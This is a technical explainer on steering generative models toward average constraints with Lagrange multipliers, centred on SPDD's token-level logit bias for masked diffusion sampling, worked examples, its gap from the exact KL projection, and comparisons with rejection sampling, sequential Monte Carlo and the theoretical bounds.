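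In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, step 2 means bidding v/(1 + μ) for an advertisement worth v. With μ = 0.5, the advertiser bids £2 for one worth £3. If the second-highest bid is £1.80, the advertiser wins and pays 80p more than the £1 allowance. An additive update with η = 0.1 then raises μ to 0.58. If the advertiser had lost, it would have spent nothing and μ would have fallen to 0.4.

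Each auction gives a noisy estimate of the dual function's slope, which is correct on average when requests are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Lu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the reward lost relative to the best plan made with all requests known in advance. With a step size proportional to 1/√T over T auctions, regret grows no faster than √T, so quadrupling the number of auctions doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on regret per auction. No algorithm can improve on this rate under the same assumptions. The step size is a compromise, since large steps make the multiplier fluctuate with the noise and small ones take too long to reach the right value. In a simulation with 12 advertisers and 2,500 random trials, regret grew at the predicted rate.

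*The Best of Many Worlds* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) extends the analysis to other kinds of request sequence. The √T rate still holds when requests follow seasonal patterns. If an adversary chooses the requests, the algorithm still obtains a fixed fraction of the best possible reward, but its regret no longer becomes negligible. Whatever the sequence, the budget never runs out much before the end.

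Lu and colleagues consider a version that also rewards spreading choices across advertisers, measured by entropy. The best action is then a softmax over the advertisers' rewards minus their prices, so the prices act as a logit bias. This maps closely onto text generation, where the requests are positions to fill, the rewards are log-probabilities, and the budget becomes a target to reach, which flips the sign of the bias.

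The guarantees carry over less well. An advertiser's bid doesn't change which auctions come next, whereas every token a sampler chooses changes the model's later predictions. A story also has only 256 positions, so a guarantee about long runs is of limited use. An advertiser can always stay within a budget by not spending. Once the price is high enough, the best action costs less than the allowance and the price comes down, which is how Lu and colleagues prove that it stays bounded. But a sampler that must meet a floor on ocean words may have no way to do so where the model gives them almost no probability.

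### Targets out of reach

If no output can reach the target, the shortfall stays positive at every λ. For example, a request for 300 ocean words in 256 tokens always falls short by at least 44. The additive update then raises λ by at least 44η at each step, and the mirror descent update raises it exponentially. Theoretical work usually rules this case out by assuming Slater's condition, which requires some distribution to meet every constraint with room to spare. Hadou and colleagues use it to guarantee a finite optimal multiplier.

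The bound that Tomasi and colleagues prove for SPDD's expected violation shows the same difficulty near the limit. Up to a constant, it is

(1/η) · log( (η + 1) / (b_max − R/L) )

where b_max is the largest contribution of a single token and R/L is the target per position. With η = 2, the logarithm is 1.1 for a target of ten ocean words and 4.9 for a target of 250, and it grows without limit as the target approaches 256.

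Implementations cap the multiplier, which turns the requirement into a penalty. The best distribution then minimises the KL divergence plus λ_max times any remaining shortfall, so it may miss the target rather than move arbitrarily far from the pretrained model. Reaching the cap doesn't prove that a target is impossible. In some of Tomasi and colleagues' runs, λ reached the cap at the first step, although the model could easily produce ten ocean words.

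### Several constraints on different scales

With several constraints, the slope of the dual function is a list of shortfalls, one per constraint, and its curvature is minus the covariance matrix of the contributions. The off-diagonal covariances measure how much raising one multiplier shifts the other averages.

Units also start to matter. Suppose a chemist constrains a molecule's weight in daltons and its number of nitrogen and oxygen atoms. If the standard deviations are 50 daltons and 2 atoms, the variances are 2,500 and 4. Dual ascent is stable near the solution only if the step size η is below 2 divided by the variance, so the limits for the two constraints taken separately are 0.0008 and 0.5. A single step size small enough for the weight constraint would barely move the multiplier for atoms.

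Rescaling solves this, because dividing a contribution and its target by a constant c while multiplying λ by c leaves the bias unchanged. In the original units, rescaling divides the additive update's step size by c² but the mirror descent update's by only c, so mirror descent is less sensitive to units. Lu and colleagues note that such rescaling can bring every constraint to the same target level. For this pair of molecular constraints, Tomasi and colleagues give each its own multiplier, starting value and step size, and rescale the starting values and step sizes by the range of the token scores.

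Rescaling can't remove conflicts between constraints. Hadou and colleagues sampled investment portfolios of 500 assets under 521 constraints on variance, sector exposure and diversification. Without constraints, the worst violation was 0.023 for the variance limits and 0.0004 for the minimum sector exposures. With updated multipliers, their trained sampler eliminated the variance violations, but the worst violation of the minimum sector exposures rose to 0.035.

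## How does a masked diffusion sampler apply the multiplier at each step?

SPDD, Tomasi and colleagues' method, searches for the multiplier λ while generating a single output. *Twist, Don't Tilt* describes an ordinary masked diffusion step in terms of a denoiser (the network), a scheduler that selects which positions to reveal, and a decoder that draws their tokens. SPDD adds its bias between the denoiser and the decoder, then adjusts λ based on the tokens drawn.

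### From whole runs to single tokens

The sampler starts from the all-mask sequence x_T and reaches the finished output x₀ after T steps. A run is the whole chain from x_T to x₀, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Tomasi and colleagues look for the distribution r over runs that has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's distribution while keeping the average total contribution at or above R.

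The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the divergence splits into one term per step. This is the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(r(run) ‖ p(run)) = Σₜ average of KL( r(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) ‖ p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) )

The average is over the partly filled sequences xₜ₊₁ that r reaches. The starting sequence adds nothing because it is all masks under both distributions.

Positions filled in the same step are independent under the base model, and SPDD keeps them independent under r. Each step's term therefore splits again into one term per position, which reduces a problem over 8,192²⁵⁶ possible stories to a series of choices among 8,192 tokens.

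These choices still depend on one another. They share the target R, and each term is an average over sequences that earlier choices produced. No sampler can compute that average, so SPDD uses only the run it is on and treats each new set of predictions as an arrival, much as the advertiser of Lu and colleagues treats each auction. Write aⱼ for the probability that the constrained sampler gives token j at a position. The online problem is then, with both sums running over positions as the sampler fills them,

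maximise Σ aⱼ · log pⱼ + entropy of a

subject to Σ aⱼ · bⱼ ≥ R

The first line is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. The sampler fills each position exactly once, so there are L positions to share the target, and each gets a quota of R/L. This corresponds to the advertiser's £1 allowance per auction. At a given price λ, the best choice for one position maximises

Σⱼ aⱼ · ( log pⱼ + λ · (bⱼ − R/L) ) − Σⱼ aⱼ · log aⱼ

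Setting the derivative to zero makes aⱼ proportional to pⱼ · exp(λ · (bⱼ − R/L)). The quota contributes the same factor for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are renormalised:

aⱼ = pⱼ · exp(λ · bⱼ) / Σᵢ pᵢ · exp(λ · bᵢ)

This is the same exponential tilt, applied to one token instead of a whole story, and it adds a bias of λ · b to the logits. The quota R/L affects only the updates to λ.

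### The algorithm

The sampler starts with every position masked, a slack S of zero and a small positive multiplier λ₀. At each step it does the following.

1. Run the network once on the current sequence to get a log-probability for every token at every masked position.
2. Add λ · bⱼ to the log-probability of each token j.
3. Apply softmax, so that the probabilities at each position sum to one again.
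4. Choose the positions to reveal and draw their tokens from the biased distributions.
5. For each newly revealed token, add R/L − b to S.
6. Set λ to λ₀ · exp(η · S), or to the cap if that is lower.

A positive S means that the output is behind its quota. Tomasi and colleagues sum b − R/L and put a minus sign in the exponent, which is equivalent. Step 6 is the mirror descent update, applied to the tokens the sampler drew rather than to their expected contributions.

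At each step, SPDD's extra work is one vector addition per masked position, plus some bookkeeping. In the ocean task, this takes at most 256 × 8,192, or about 2.1 million, additions per step, while one run of the 142-million-weight network takes roughly 70 billion operations. SPDD runs the network only once per step and needs no gradients.

The scheduler determines whether the bias affects the order in which tokens are revealed. In the sampler of Sahoo and colleagues, every masked position has the same chance of being revealed at a given step. With 256 evenly paced steps, that chance is 1/256 at the first step, 1/255 at the second, and so on, reaching 1 at the last. A bias on the token prediction changes which token appears but not these chances. About 37% of steps reveal nothing, which leaves S and λ unchanged. With a scheduler that reveals the most confident predictions first, the bias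 can also change the order. If the scheduler measures confidence after the bias is applied, a large λ makes ocean words the most confident predictions, so the sampler reveals them first.

### A run with eight positions

In this example, the output has eight tokens and the target is two ocean words, so the quota R/L is 0.25. Both η and λ₀ are 1, and the sampler reveals one token per step. We assume the base model gives ocean words a combined probability of 10% at each position until the first one appears, and 20% afterwards, because a revealed ocean word makes others more likely.

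| Step | λ | Base probability of an ocean word | Biased probability | Token drawn | Slack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10% | 23% | other | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 10% | 29% | other | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 10% | 37% | other | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 10% | 48% | ocean | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 20% | 40% | other | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.28 | 20% | 47% | other | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.65 | 20% | 57% | ocean | −0.25 |
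| 8 | 0.78 | 20% | 35% | other | 0.00 |

Each ocean word multiplies λ by exp(−0.75), and every other word multiplies it by exp(0.25). The final slack is always R minus the total contribution, so here it is zero.

The update rule doesn't depend on how many steps remain. If the seventh token had been a miss, λ would have been 2.12 at the last step and the chance of an ocean word 67%, so about a third of such runs would finish one word short. With η = 2, the same history would give λ = 4.48 and a chance of 96%.

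In the real ocean task, the quota is only 10/256, or 0.039. With η = 2, each ordinary token raises λ by 8% and each ocean word cuts it by 85%, so it takes about 25 ordinary tokens to reverse the effect of one ocean word. The base model averages 0.3 ocean words per story, and raising that to the target rate of one token in 26 requires a λ of about 3.5. Starting from 0.5, λ reaches that value after about 25 ordinary tokens, a tenth of the story.

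The derivation uses a single multiplier for the whole sequence, but most of the experiments use a per-position λ, which Tomasi and colleagues found somewhat more effective on playlists.

### Which shortfall should the update use?

The rule described so far is the accumulated slack, S = n · R/L − c, where n is the number of tokens the sampler has revealed and c is their total contribution. The target, n · R/L, grows with each revealed token, so a story with no ocean words after ten tokens is only 0.39 behind.

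Instantaneous slack compares c with the full target R from the start, so S = R − c. In the ocean task, S is 10 before the sampler reveals any tokens. The multiplier is then λ₀ · exp(10η), which is about 150 times λ₀ for η = 0.5 and nearly 500 million times λ₀ for η = 2, so it reaches the cap at once. With η = 0.1 the factor is only 2.7, so the rule is quite gentle at a small step size.

A multiplier of 10 would multiply the odds of an ocean word by 22,000, which turns a probability of 0.12% into 96%. Nearly every position filled early would then get an ocean word, when the network has almost no context for predicting where one fits. The sampler can't replace these words, so all later predictions are conditioned on them. In one run with η = 0.5, instantaneous slack placed 11 of its 21 ocean words in the first quarter of the steps, while a run with accumulated slack placed 4 of its 15 there.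 The story from the instantaneous run awkwardly describes a dolphin that "was a fish of a shiny tail".

Tomasi and colleagues liken this to bang-bang control, in which a controller switches between its extreme settings, as a thermostat turns a boiler fully on or fully off. But lowering λ can't undo what the sampler did while λ was at the cap. When the target is met, the multiplier returns to λ₀, not to zero, and it falls further only as the output overshoots. In the eight-token example, instantaneous slack would give a starting λ of 7.4 and a 99% chance of an ocean word. After two ocean words, λ would be back at 1, and the next position would still have a 40% chance of a third.

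SPDD could in principle run on a sampler that remasks tokens, such as those in *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (2025), but whenever the sampler remasked a token, SPDD would have to remove that token's entry from the slack. Otherwise it would count ocean words that are no longer in the story. Tomasi and colleagues leave samplers that allow later corrections to future work.

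Optimistic slack adds a forecast. At each step the sampler adds up the contributions that the network's current predictions imply for the positions still masked. Call this expected contribution E. The forecast shortfall is M = R − c − E. The optimistic slack is

S = (R − c) + w · M − w′ · M′

where w is the fraction of positions already revealed, and w′ and M′ are the values from the previous step. The weight w keeps early forecasts, which are unreliable, from having much effect. (This follows the version in the paper's appendix. Taken literally, the formula in its main text adds almost the full target to the slack at every step.)

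Suppose 127 of 256 positions are filled, with three ocean words so far and two more expected, so M′ = 5. The next token is *beach*, and the network now expects three more ocean words from the remaining positions. M falls to 3, and the correction is 0.5 · 3 − 0.496 · 5, or about −1. The slack is therefore 5 instead of 6, and with η = 0.5 the multiplier is about 39% lower than under instantaneous slack. If the forecast stays at 3 for another step, the correction is close to zero. Because only a change in the forecast matters, optimistic slack drops briefly when the forecast improves but otherwise stays close to instantaneous slack. A large η therefore drives it to the cap in the same way.

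The idea comes from optimistic mirror descent, which *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013) analyses for a learner who can partly predict the next gradient. The bound on the learner's regret shrinks as these predictions improve. In SPDD, the forecast takes little extra compute because it uses predictions the network has already produced.

The experiments also include a rule called "early", which is not among the three that Tomasi and colleagues define in their main text. At step sizes of 0.5 and above, it behaves much like instantaneous slack, with λ at the cap from the first step.

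### Choosing the contributions

The word list for the ocean task is easy to write, but it matches words regardless of meaning. In one sample story, the verb in "wave their ball" counts as an ocean word. A word missing from the list gets no bias, even if it is closely related to the sea. If the tokeniser splits a listed word into several pieces, the designer also has to decide which piece to count, since giving each piece a full point would count the word more than once.

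For molecular weight, b is the mass of the atom that a token represents, from 12 for carbon to 127 for iodine, and is zero for brackets and ring markers. The model's strings have 72 positions, so a target of 350 daltons gives a quota of about 4.9 per position. A carbon atom puts the molecule 7.1 daltons ahead of the quota, and a bracket puts it 4.9 behind. SMILES strings usually leave hydrogen atoms implicit, so the sum omits about 6 of benzene's 78 daltons. Tomasi and colleagues therefore judge success by the weight of the heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms.

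The choice of contribution also determines how the molecule gets heavier. Because the bias is proportional to mass, λ = 0.05 multiplies the odds of iodine against carbon by about 310. The sampler may then meet the target with a few heavy atoms when a chemist wanted a larger carbon skeleton. Giving every atom the same contribution and setting a target for the number of atoms would avoid favoring heavy elements.

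In the playlist task, each token stands for a cluster of tracks with similar audio, and b is the share of those tracks tagged with the target genre. If 15 of a cluster's 50 tracks are tagged as k-pop, its token contributes 0.3. The sum of these shares over a playlist would be the expected number of k-pop tracks if the system picked a track at random from each cluster. It actually picks the track nearest the cluster's centre, so the sum is only an estimate.

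The shares are also mostly tiny. Of the 3,887 tokens in the vocabulary, about 19% have at least one k-pop track but only 0.5% have a k-pop majority, and the average share is 0.019. With λ = 5, a token with a share of 0.02 gets a bias of 0.1, which raises its odds by about 10%. A token made up entirely of k-pop gets a bias of 5, which multiplies its odds by 148. The bias therefore mainly favors the few tokens that are mostly k-pop, so playlists come from a small pool when λ is high.

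Contributions can also vary by position. For playlists, Tomasi and colleagues try weighting early positions more heavily, so that tracks in the target genre come first. This might be useful for a themed radio station, even if some of those tracks suit the listener less well.

A motif of several tokens is harder to score. In SMILES, a benzene ring is c1ccccc1, where each *c* is a carbon atom in an aromatic ring and the two 1s mark where the ring closes. (Tomasi and colleagues print the motif with only five carbons.) A *c* contributes only if its neighbours match the motif, which may begin anywhere in the string. SPDD therefore uses scores that depend on the position and on the tokens already visible, so a *c*'s contribution changes as the string fills up. Step 2 of the algorithm allows this because it can add a different vector at each position and sampling step, but changing scores fit the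 derivation less well, since it assumes that a token's contribution is known and fixed.

### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, the sampler keeps a separate slack for each and adds all their biases in step 2. A nitrogen atom, for example, counts 14 towards molecular weight and 1 towards the number of nitrogen and oxygen atoms.

Without rescaling, these two multipliers would change at very different rates. Suppose the targets are 350 daltons and five nitrogen or oxygen atoms, with η = 0.2 for both. A sampler that is ten quotas behind is short by 49 daltons and 0.7 atoms. The count's multiplier then rises by 15%, while the weight's multiplier grows by a factor of about 17,000. Dividing the weight's η by the range of the atomic masses, about 127, cuts that growth to 8%, which is comparable to the count's 15%. The weight's starting value λ₀ must also be divided by this range,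 since otherwise iodine would get 127 times the largest bias that the count can give any token.

Even with rescaling, two large biases can make the sampler likely to choose tokens that the base model would rarely place in that context. In SMILES, one misplaced token can invalidate the whole string.

### Properties that do not split

Many useful properties are not a sum over tokens. The usual measure of drug-likeness, QED, is an example. *Optimizing interactions to protein binding sites by integrating docking-scoring strategies* lists its eight ingredients: molecular weight, a measure of how readily the molecule dissolves in fat as opposed to water, hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors, polar surface area, rotatable bonds, aromatic rings, and structural alerts, which are fragments known to cause trouble. A desirability function dᵢ converts each ingredient into a score, and QED is the weighted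 geometric mean of the eight scores:

QED = exp( Σᵢ wᵢ · log dᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ )

The logarithm of QED is a sum over the eight molecular properties it combines, not over tokens. An extra carbon atom makes a very light molecule more drug-like and a very heavy one less so, so carbon has no fixed contribution. A structural alert depends on several atoms at once.

The number of rings is a borderline case. In a valid SMILES string, every ring has a pair of matching markers, so a contribution of 0.5 per marker gives the correct total for a finished molecule. But the sum can be a poor guide while the sampler is building the molecule, because the bias would favour each marker whether or not its partner ever appeared, and an unpaired marker makes the string invalid.

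*Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) steers both QED and ring count without splitting them. It trains its guidance on a yes-or-no label for whether a molecule is in the top tenth of the dataset for the chosen property. This works for any property that software can calculate for a finished molecule, but each new property needs its own training. A chemist using SPDD could instead constrain the components of QED that do split, for instance by setting a minimum and maximum for average weight, and leave the rest to the base model. Tomasi and colleagues suggest that better estimates of the slack from partial sequences could also help with properties like QED. Such estimates would be hardest early in a run, when most of the string is still masked and there is no molecule to evaluate.

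## How close does the step-by-step bias come to the true projection?

The KL projection reweights whole stories, while SPDD reweights one token at a time. SPDD's logit bias accounts for a token's own contribution, but not for how that token makes later ocean words more or less likely. The two would agree if tokens had no such effect on later words.

### The missing future term

The gap is easiest to see in an autoregressive model. Start from the exact tilt, r(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · b(x)) / Z, and add up r over every story that begins with the tokens x₁ to xₜ. The sum is the probability that a story from the tilted model opens this way. Dividing it by the same sum for the opening without xₜ gives the exact rule for the next token:

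r(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · exp(λ · b(xₜ)) · V(x₁ … xₜ)

V(x₁ … xₜ) = average of exp( λ · (b(xₜ₊₁) + … + b(x_L)) ) over the base model's continuations

The factors p and exp(λ · b) together give the biased distribution, which leaves out V, the future-value term. For example, SPDD gives the word *boat* no bias because it is not on the list of ocean words. But a story that mentions a boat is more likely to go on to mention a dolphin, so V is higher after *boat* and the exact rule makes the word more probable.

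V has no effect when it is the same for every candidate token, because renormalising removes a common factor. This happens when the base model's tokens are independent, since no choice then affects later tokens, and at the last token, where nothing follows. Otherwise, the bias doesn't account for how the current choice affects later tokens.

The same formula holds for a masked diffusion model, where V averages over the ways of filling the positions still masked. If the sampler fills several positions in one step, V depends on all the new tokens together, so the exact rule requires drawing them jointly, whereas SPDD draws them independently.

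SPDD's derivation drops V by treating the log-probabilities at each step as constants. Tomasi and colleagues do this after splitting the divergence into one term per step, on the grounds that the sampler has observed the log-probabilities by the time it chooses a token. That is true of the current step, but the choice changes the log-probabilities at later steps. The simplification saves a lot of computation, because estimating V by brute force would mean finishing several stories for each of 8,192 candidate tokens at every step.

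### A two-token example

Suppose an output has two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The second is a target word with probability 0.8 after A and 0.1 after B, so the word appears in 45% of outputs. The aim is to raise this to 60%.

| | Base model | Exact tilt | Token-level bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(λ) | 1 | 1.83 | 3.33 |
| First token is A | 50% | 61% | 50% |
| Target word after A | 80% | 88% | 93% |
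| Target word after B | 10% | 17% | 27% |
| Target word overall | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| KL divergence from the base model, in nats | 0 | 0.045 | 0.091 |

The exact tilt multiplies the odds of the target word by 1.83. The future term is then 0.8 · 1.83 + 0.2 = 1.67 after A and 0.1 · 1.83 + 0.9 = 1.08 after B, so A becomes about 1.5 times as likely as B. The token-level bias leaves both at 50% because neither is the target word. It therefore has to change the second token more to meet the same constraint, and its KL divergence from the base model is twice as large.

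The extra 0.046 nats comes entirely from the first token. Among samplers that leave A at 50%, the bias reaches 60% with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. But it has to add the target word where the base model gives it low probability, and after B it nearly triples that probability. If the target word were "dolphin", a story would mention dolphins in kitchen scenes more often, and move to the beach less often, than it would under the true projection.

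With exp(λ) = 1.83, the right factor for whole outputs, the token-level bias produces the target word in only 52% of outputs.

A masked diffusion model can partly avoid the problem because of its filling order. If the sampler fills the second position first, the network gives the target word a probability of 45%, averaged over both possible first tokens, and a factor of 1.83 raises this to 60%. When the sampler then fills the first position, the network's prediction depends on the second word, so A is more likely if that word is the target. This gives the exact tilt. If the order is random, the bias needs a factor of about 2.26, and the KL divergence from the pretrained model is 0.061 nats per run, between the two figures in the table.

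SPDD also departs from the projection by changing λ during sampling, which adds KL divergence even when tokens are independent. Take two independent positions, each with a 20% chance of a target word, and a target of one such word on average. The exact tilt raises both chances to 50%, for a KL divergence of 0.446 nats from the original model. Suppose a sampler instead sets the second chance to 40% if the first position has a target word and 60% if it doesn't. The average is still one, but the KL divergence rises to 0.466 nats. However, 60% of outputs now have exactly one target word, compared with 50% under the exact tilt.

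### Ocean words come in clusters

The importance of the future term for the ocean stories depends on how far the base model's tokens are from being independent, and they are very far from it. Stories average 0.3 ocean words. If tokens were independent, about one story in a trillion would have ten or more, but Tomasi and colleagues observed one in 200. Most stories have no ocean words, and a few are about the sea and have many.

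The exact projection would use this by producing more stories about the sea. Its KL divergence is at most 5.3 nats, the divergence that results from keeping only the base stories with ten or more ocean words. A token-level bias acting on independent tokens would have to raise the rate of ocean words at each of 256 positions from 0.12% to 3.9%, for a total divergence of about 25.6 nats. SPDD probably does better, since each ocean word it places makes further ones more likely. Where it falls between these figures is unknown, because no experiment measures the divergence over whole stories. The KL values that Tomasi and colleagues report compare only how often each token appears, not which tokens appear together.

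### Estimating the future value

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same gap in LARA, their method for limiting the average harm of a language model's replies, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They derive their multiplier for complete replies and call its use in token-level decoding a heuristic. Computing the exact probability of the next token would require a sum over all possible future tokens, which they call intractable. They add that every token-level method of this type already relies on the same approximation.

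One fix is to train a network to predict what will follow. Chittepu and colleagues tested three ways of scoring an unfinished reply. ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete replies, so it is poorly suited to fragments. PARGS trains on fragments, but assumes that each has the same preference label as the full reply it came from. CD-Q trains a network to estimate the expected future reward, and it performed best. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training target, although their experiment didn't isolate it from the methods' other differences.

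Expected future reward only approximates V, which averages an exponential. In the two-token example, the difference hardly matters. Giving A and B biases of λ times their expected future contributions, 0.8 and 0.1, gives A a probability of 60.5%, compared with the exact figure of 60.6%. The approximation is worse when words cluster, because a few continuations with twenty ocean words can dominate the average of the exponential while barely changing the expected count.

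SPDD's optimistic slack doesn't supply the missing term, because it makes only one forecast for the current sequence. To favour *boat* over *garden*, the sampler would need a separate forecast for each.

Unless P = NP, no method can compute the future term both exactly and quickly for every constraint. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) prove this for hard rules in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. They construct a model that writes a difficult puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions, which can be checked quickly. Under the exact constrained distribution, a puzzle can appear only if it has a solution, so an autoregressive model that matched this distribution would have to determine which puzzles are solvable before writing any solution. If it could do so in polynomial time, P would equal NP. The theorem concerns a worst case,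 and counting ocean words is a much simpler constraint.

### Rejection sampling

A sampler doesn't need the future term if it checks only finished outputs. For a hard rule, it draws outputs from the base model until one satisfies the rule. The accepted outputs follow the exact constrained distribution, because discarding the failures doesn't change the relative odds of the rest.

The same idea works for an average if the sampler accepts outputs with different probabilities. In the two-token example, it would keep every output with the target word and 1/1.83, or 55%, of the rest. This reproduces the exact tilt and discards only a quarter of the outputs. It becomes impractical when counts vary widely, because no acceptance probability can exceed 1 and outputs with low counts must therefore be accepted very rarely. With λ = 0.5, a sampler that always accepts a story with thirty ocean words can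 accept only one in 22,000 stories with ten.

For hard rules, the difficulty with rejection sampling is a low acceptance rate. Kim and colleagues generated 30-token texts with Gemma-2B, a small open-weight language model, and required each text to contain the string "amazing". Only 0.23% did. Their method, GUARD, first trains a second model to imitate the constrained distribution, then samples from that model and rejects any text that breaks the rule. This raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%. On a harder task, which required stories with a gloomy opening to end with a cheerful sentence, the rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

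Write g for the exact constrained distribution, a for the trained model, and g′ for what remains after rejection. Kim and colleagues use the Pythagorean identity to show that

KL(g ‖ a) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log(acceptance rate)

The right-hand side consists of the remaining error and the cost of rejection, neither of which can be negative. Training a to be close to g therefore limits both at once. (The exact distribution comes first in these divergences, whereas the projection minimises a divergence with the base model second.)

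A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a method is close to g. Kim and colleagues also tried prompting the model to include "amazing", which raised the acceptance rate without any training. But the word appeared mostly near the start of the text, while under g it was spread fairly evenly. The prompted texts were also more alike, scoring 0.156 on a measure of shared five-word sequences, compared with 0.040 for GUARD and 0.032 for g.

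The same caution applies to SPDD. Tomasi and colleagues suggest adding rejection sampling where every output must comply. This would remove stories with too few ocean words, but would do little about an ocean word, such as "dolphin", used where it doesn't fit. GUARD does account for later tokens, but it must be trained separately for each constraint. Its training runs drew up to 800,000 samples for "amazing" and 1.5 million for the cheerful endings.

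### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo makes corrections during generation instead of waiting for finished outputs. It keeps a group of k partial sequences, called particles, and repeats three operations:

1. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from some convenient distribution called the proposal.
2. Weight each particle by how much more probable the extension is under the target distribution than under the proposal.
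3. Draw k particles from the group with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

Particles with high weights multiply and those with low weights tend to disappear. As k grows, the results approach the target distribution.

The method can correct a logit bias with a fixed λ. The weight for each token is the sum of pᵢ · exp(λ · bᵢ) over the vocabulary, which the sampler already computes when it renormalises. In the two-token example with exp(λ) = 1.83, every particle has a weight of 1 after the first token. At the second, particles that began with A get a weight of 1.67 and those that began with B get 1.08. These weights equal the values of V, so resampling raises A to about 61%. The correction is applied one token late, which is harmless here. In a long story it may come too late, because resampling can't produce a story about the sea if every particle is already about a garden.

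*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this delay with a proposal that looks ahead. The paper covers hard rules, such as the syntax of a function call, which most current systems enforce by blocking any token that would make the output invalid.

Their smallest example shows how such blocking distorts probabilities. A model generates three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3. A sampler that blocks only digits that would make the rule impossible to satisfy chooses the first digit with equal odds. If that digit is 1, the rest must be 00, so 100 gets probability 1/2 and the other two strings get 1/4 each. The rule makes the digits depend on each other even though the base model generates them independently. When the base model's tokens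 are independent, the token-level bias is exact only if the constraint is a sum over tokens and λ stays fixed.

Blocking can also fail to produce a valid output at all. A sampler may keep opening brackets, each of them legal, until it runs out of tokens. Dang and colleagues prevent this by representing the rule as a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. They work backwards to find which states can still reach a valid finish in exactly the number of tokens left. The sampler then blocks every token that leads to any other state.

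This look-ahead shows whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely it is. To estimate that probability, they train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. Each token in a hidden Markov model depends on one of a limited number of hidden states, so they can sum exactly over all future tokens, which is infeasible with the language model. The hidden Markov model therefore gives an estimate of the future term, and the particle weights correct for the estimate's errors.

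They tested this on 1,000 function-calling tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a limit of 128 tokens. With 16 particles, ordinary blocking produced valid JSON 95.4% of the time, and the look-ahead versions always did. Ordinary blocking with 16 particles was 69.7% accurate, while the look-ahead version with the largest hidden Markov model reached 70.5% with four particles and 71.6% with 16. These gains are modest, and look-ahead without resampling can lower accuracy. On database queries, a single particle was correct 56.2% of the time with the hidden Markov model and 59.8% with ordinary blocking. With eight particles, the hidden Markov model did better, at 69.1% compared with 67.2%.

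Checking for a valid ending adds little time. Generation took 1.10 times as long as unconstrained sampling with the check, compared with 1.08 times as long with ordinary blocking. Adding the hidden Markov model raised this to between 3.1 and 10.2 times as long, depending on the number of hidden states. Training a hidden Markov model took a few GPU hours, but the same model works for different rules.

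The approach could in principle handle the ocean target too. The backward calculation would weight each ocean word by exp(λ) instead of marking tokens as allowed or blocked, giving V exactly for the hidden Markov model. Dang and colleagues don't test average constraints. Their samplers also work from left to right, so a masked diffusion model would need a version that can estimate V from a sequence with gaps throughout.

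### The bound on constraint violation

SPDD makes none of these corrections. Tomasi and colleagues instead prove one bound on how far it can miss the target and another on how much worse it can do than the best policy.

The violation bound relies on λ = λ₀ · exp(η · S) growing with the slack S. The proof identifies a threshold above which the bias overwhelms any preference of the base model:

λ* = (η + 1) · (range of log-probabilities) / (b_max − R/L)

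Once λ exceeds λ*, the sampler almost always picks a token with the largest contribution, so the shortfall stops growing. The expected violation is therefore at most about (1/η) · log(λ*/λ₀). The printed bound omits λ₀, which is the same as setting it to 1.

Tomasi and colleagues don't evaluate the bound, but it can be calculated for the ocean task. Suppose token probabilities range from one in a million to nearly one, so that log probabilities span a range of 13.8. With η = 2 and λ₀ = 0.5, λ* is about 43 and the bound is 2.2 ocean words, which is small enough to be informative for a target of ten. The bound rises to about 35 words with η = 0.1, which is too large to be useful because it exceeds the target itself.

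A cap on λ can break this argument. The algorithm that Tomasi and colleagues analyse has no cap, but their text experiments used one, and they don't give its value. Once λ reaches the cap, a growing shortfall no longer strengthens the bias. The proof still works if the cap is above λ*, but a cap of 10, for example, would be well below 43. The theorem then wouldn't guarantee that the sampler catches up, though it might in practice, since λ = 10 is already a very strong bias.

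### The bound on regret

Regret here is the amount by which SPDD's objective, the expected log-probability plus entropy, falls short of the best achievable. To bound it, Tomasi and colleagues assume that the network's predictions drift smoothly. From one step to the next, each log-probability changes by a normally distributed amount with mean at most m in size, variance σ² and covariance at most ρ between different steps or positions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

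regret ≤ (λ₀/η) · exp( η · L · T · max|b − R/L| ) + C

where T is the number of sampling steps and C is an allowance for drift and noise:

C = m · L · T · (T + 1) + √( 4 · (σ² + L·T·ρ) · log( 2·L·N·T·(N·T + 1)ᴸ / δ ) · (L·T + L²·T³) )

with N the size of the vocabulary.

Tomasi and colleagues conclude that a larger η tightens the violation bound but increases regret. This describes the trade-off reasonably well, but the numbers are far too large to guarantee anything. For the ocean task with L = T = 256, η = 2 and R = 10, the largest value of |b − R/L| is 0.961, so the bound contains e to the power of 2 · 256 · 256 · 0.961, or about 126,000. In contrast, a bias of λ on an ocean word adds at most λ nats of KL divergence per position. If λ never exceeds 10, the total for an entire story is at most 2,560 nats, whatever the sampler does.

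Much of the excess comes from one step in the proof, which allows for all 256 positions being revealed at each of the 256 steps, although the sampler reveals each position only once. Accounting for this, and for the fact that the slack can never exceed R, reduces the exponent from 126,000 to η · R = 20. The first term is then about 60 billion nats, which is still too large to be useful. Capping λ at 10 would reduce it to about 2,460 nats, so a cap helps this bound even though it can undermine the other.

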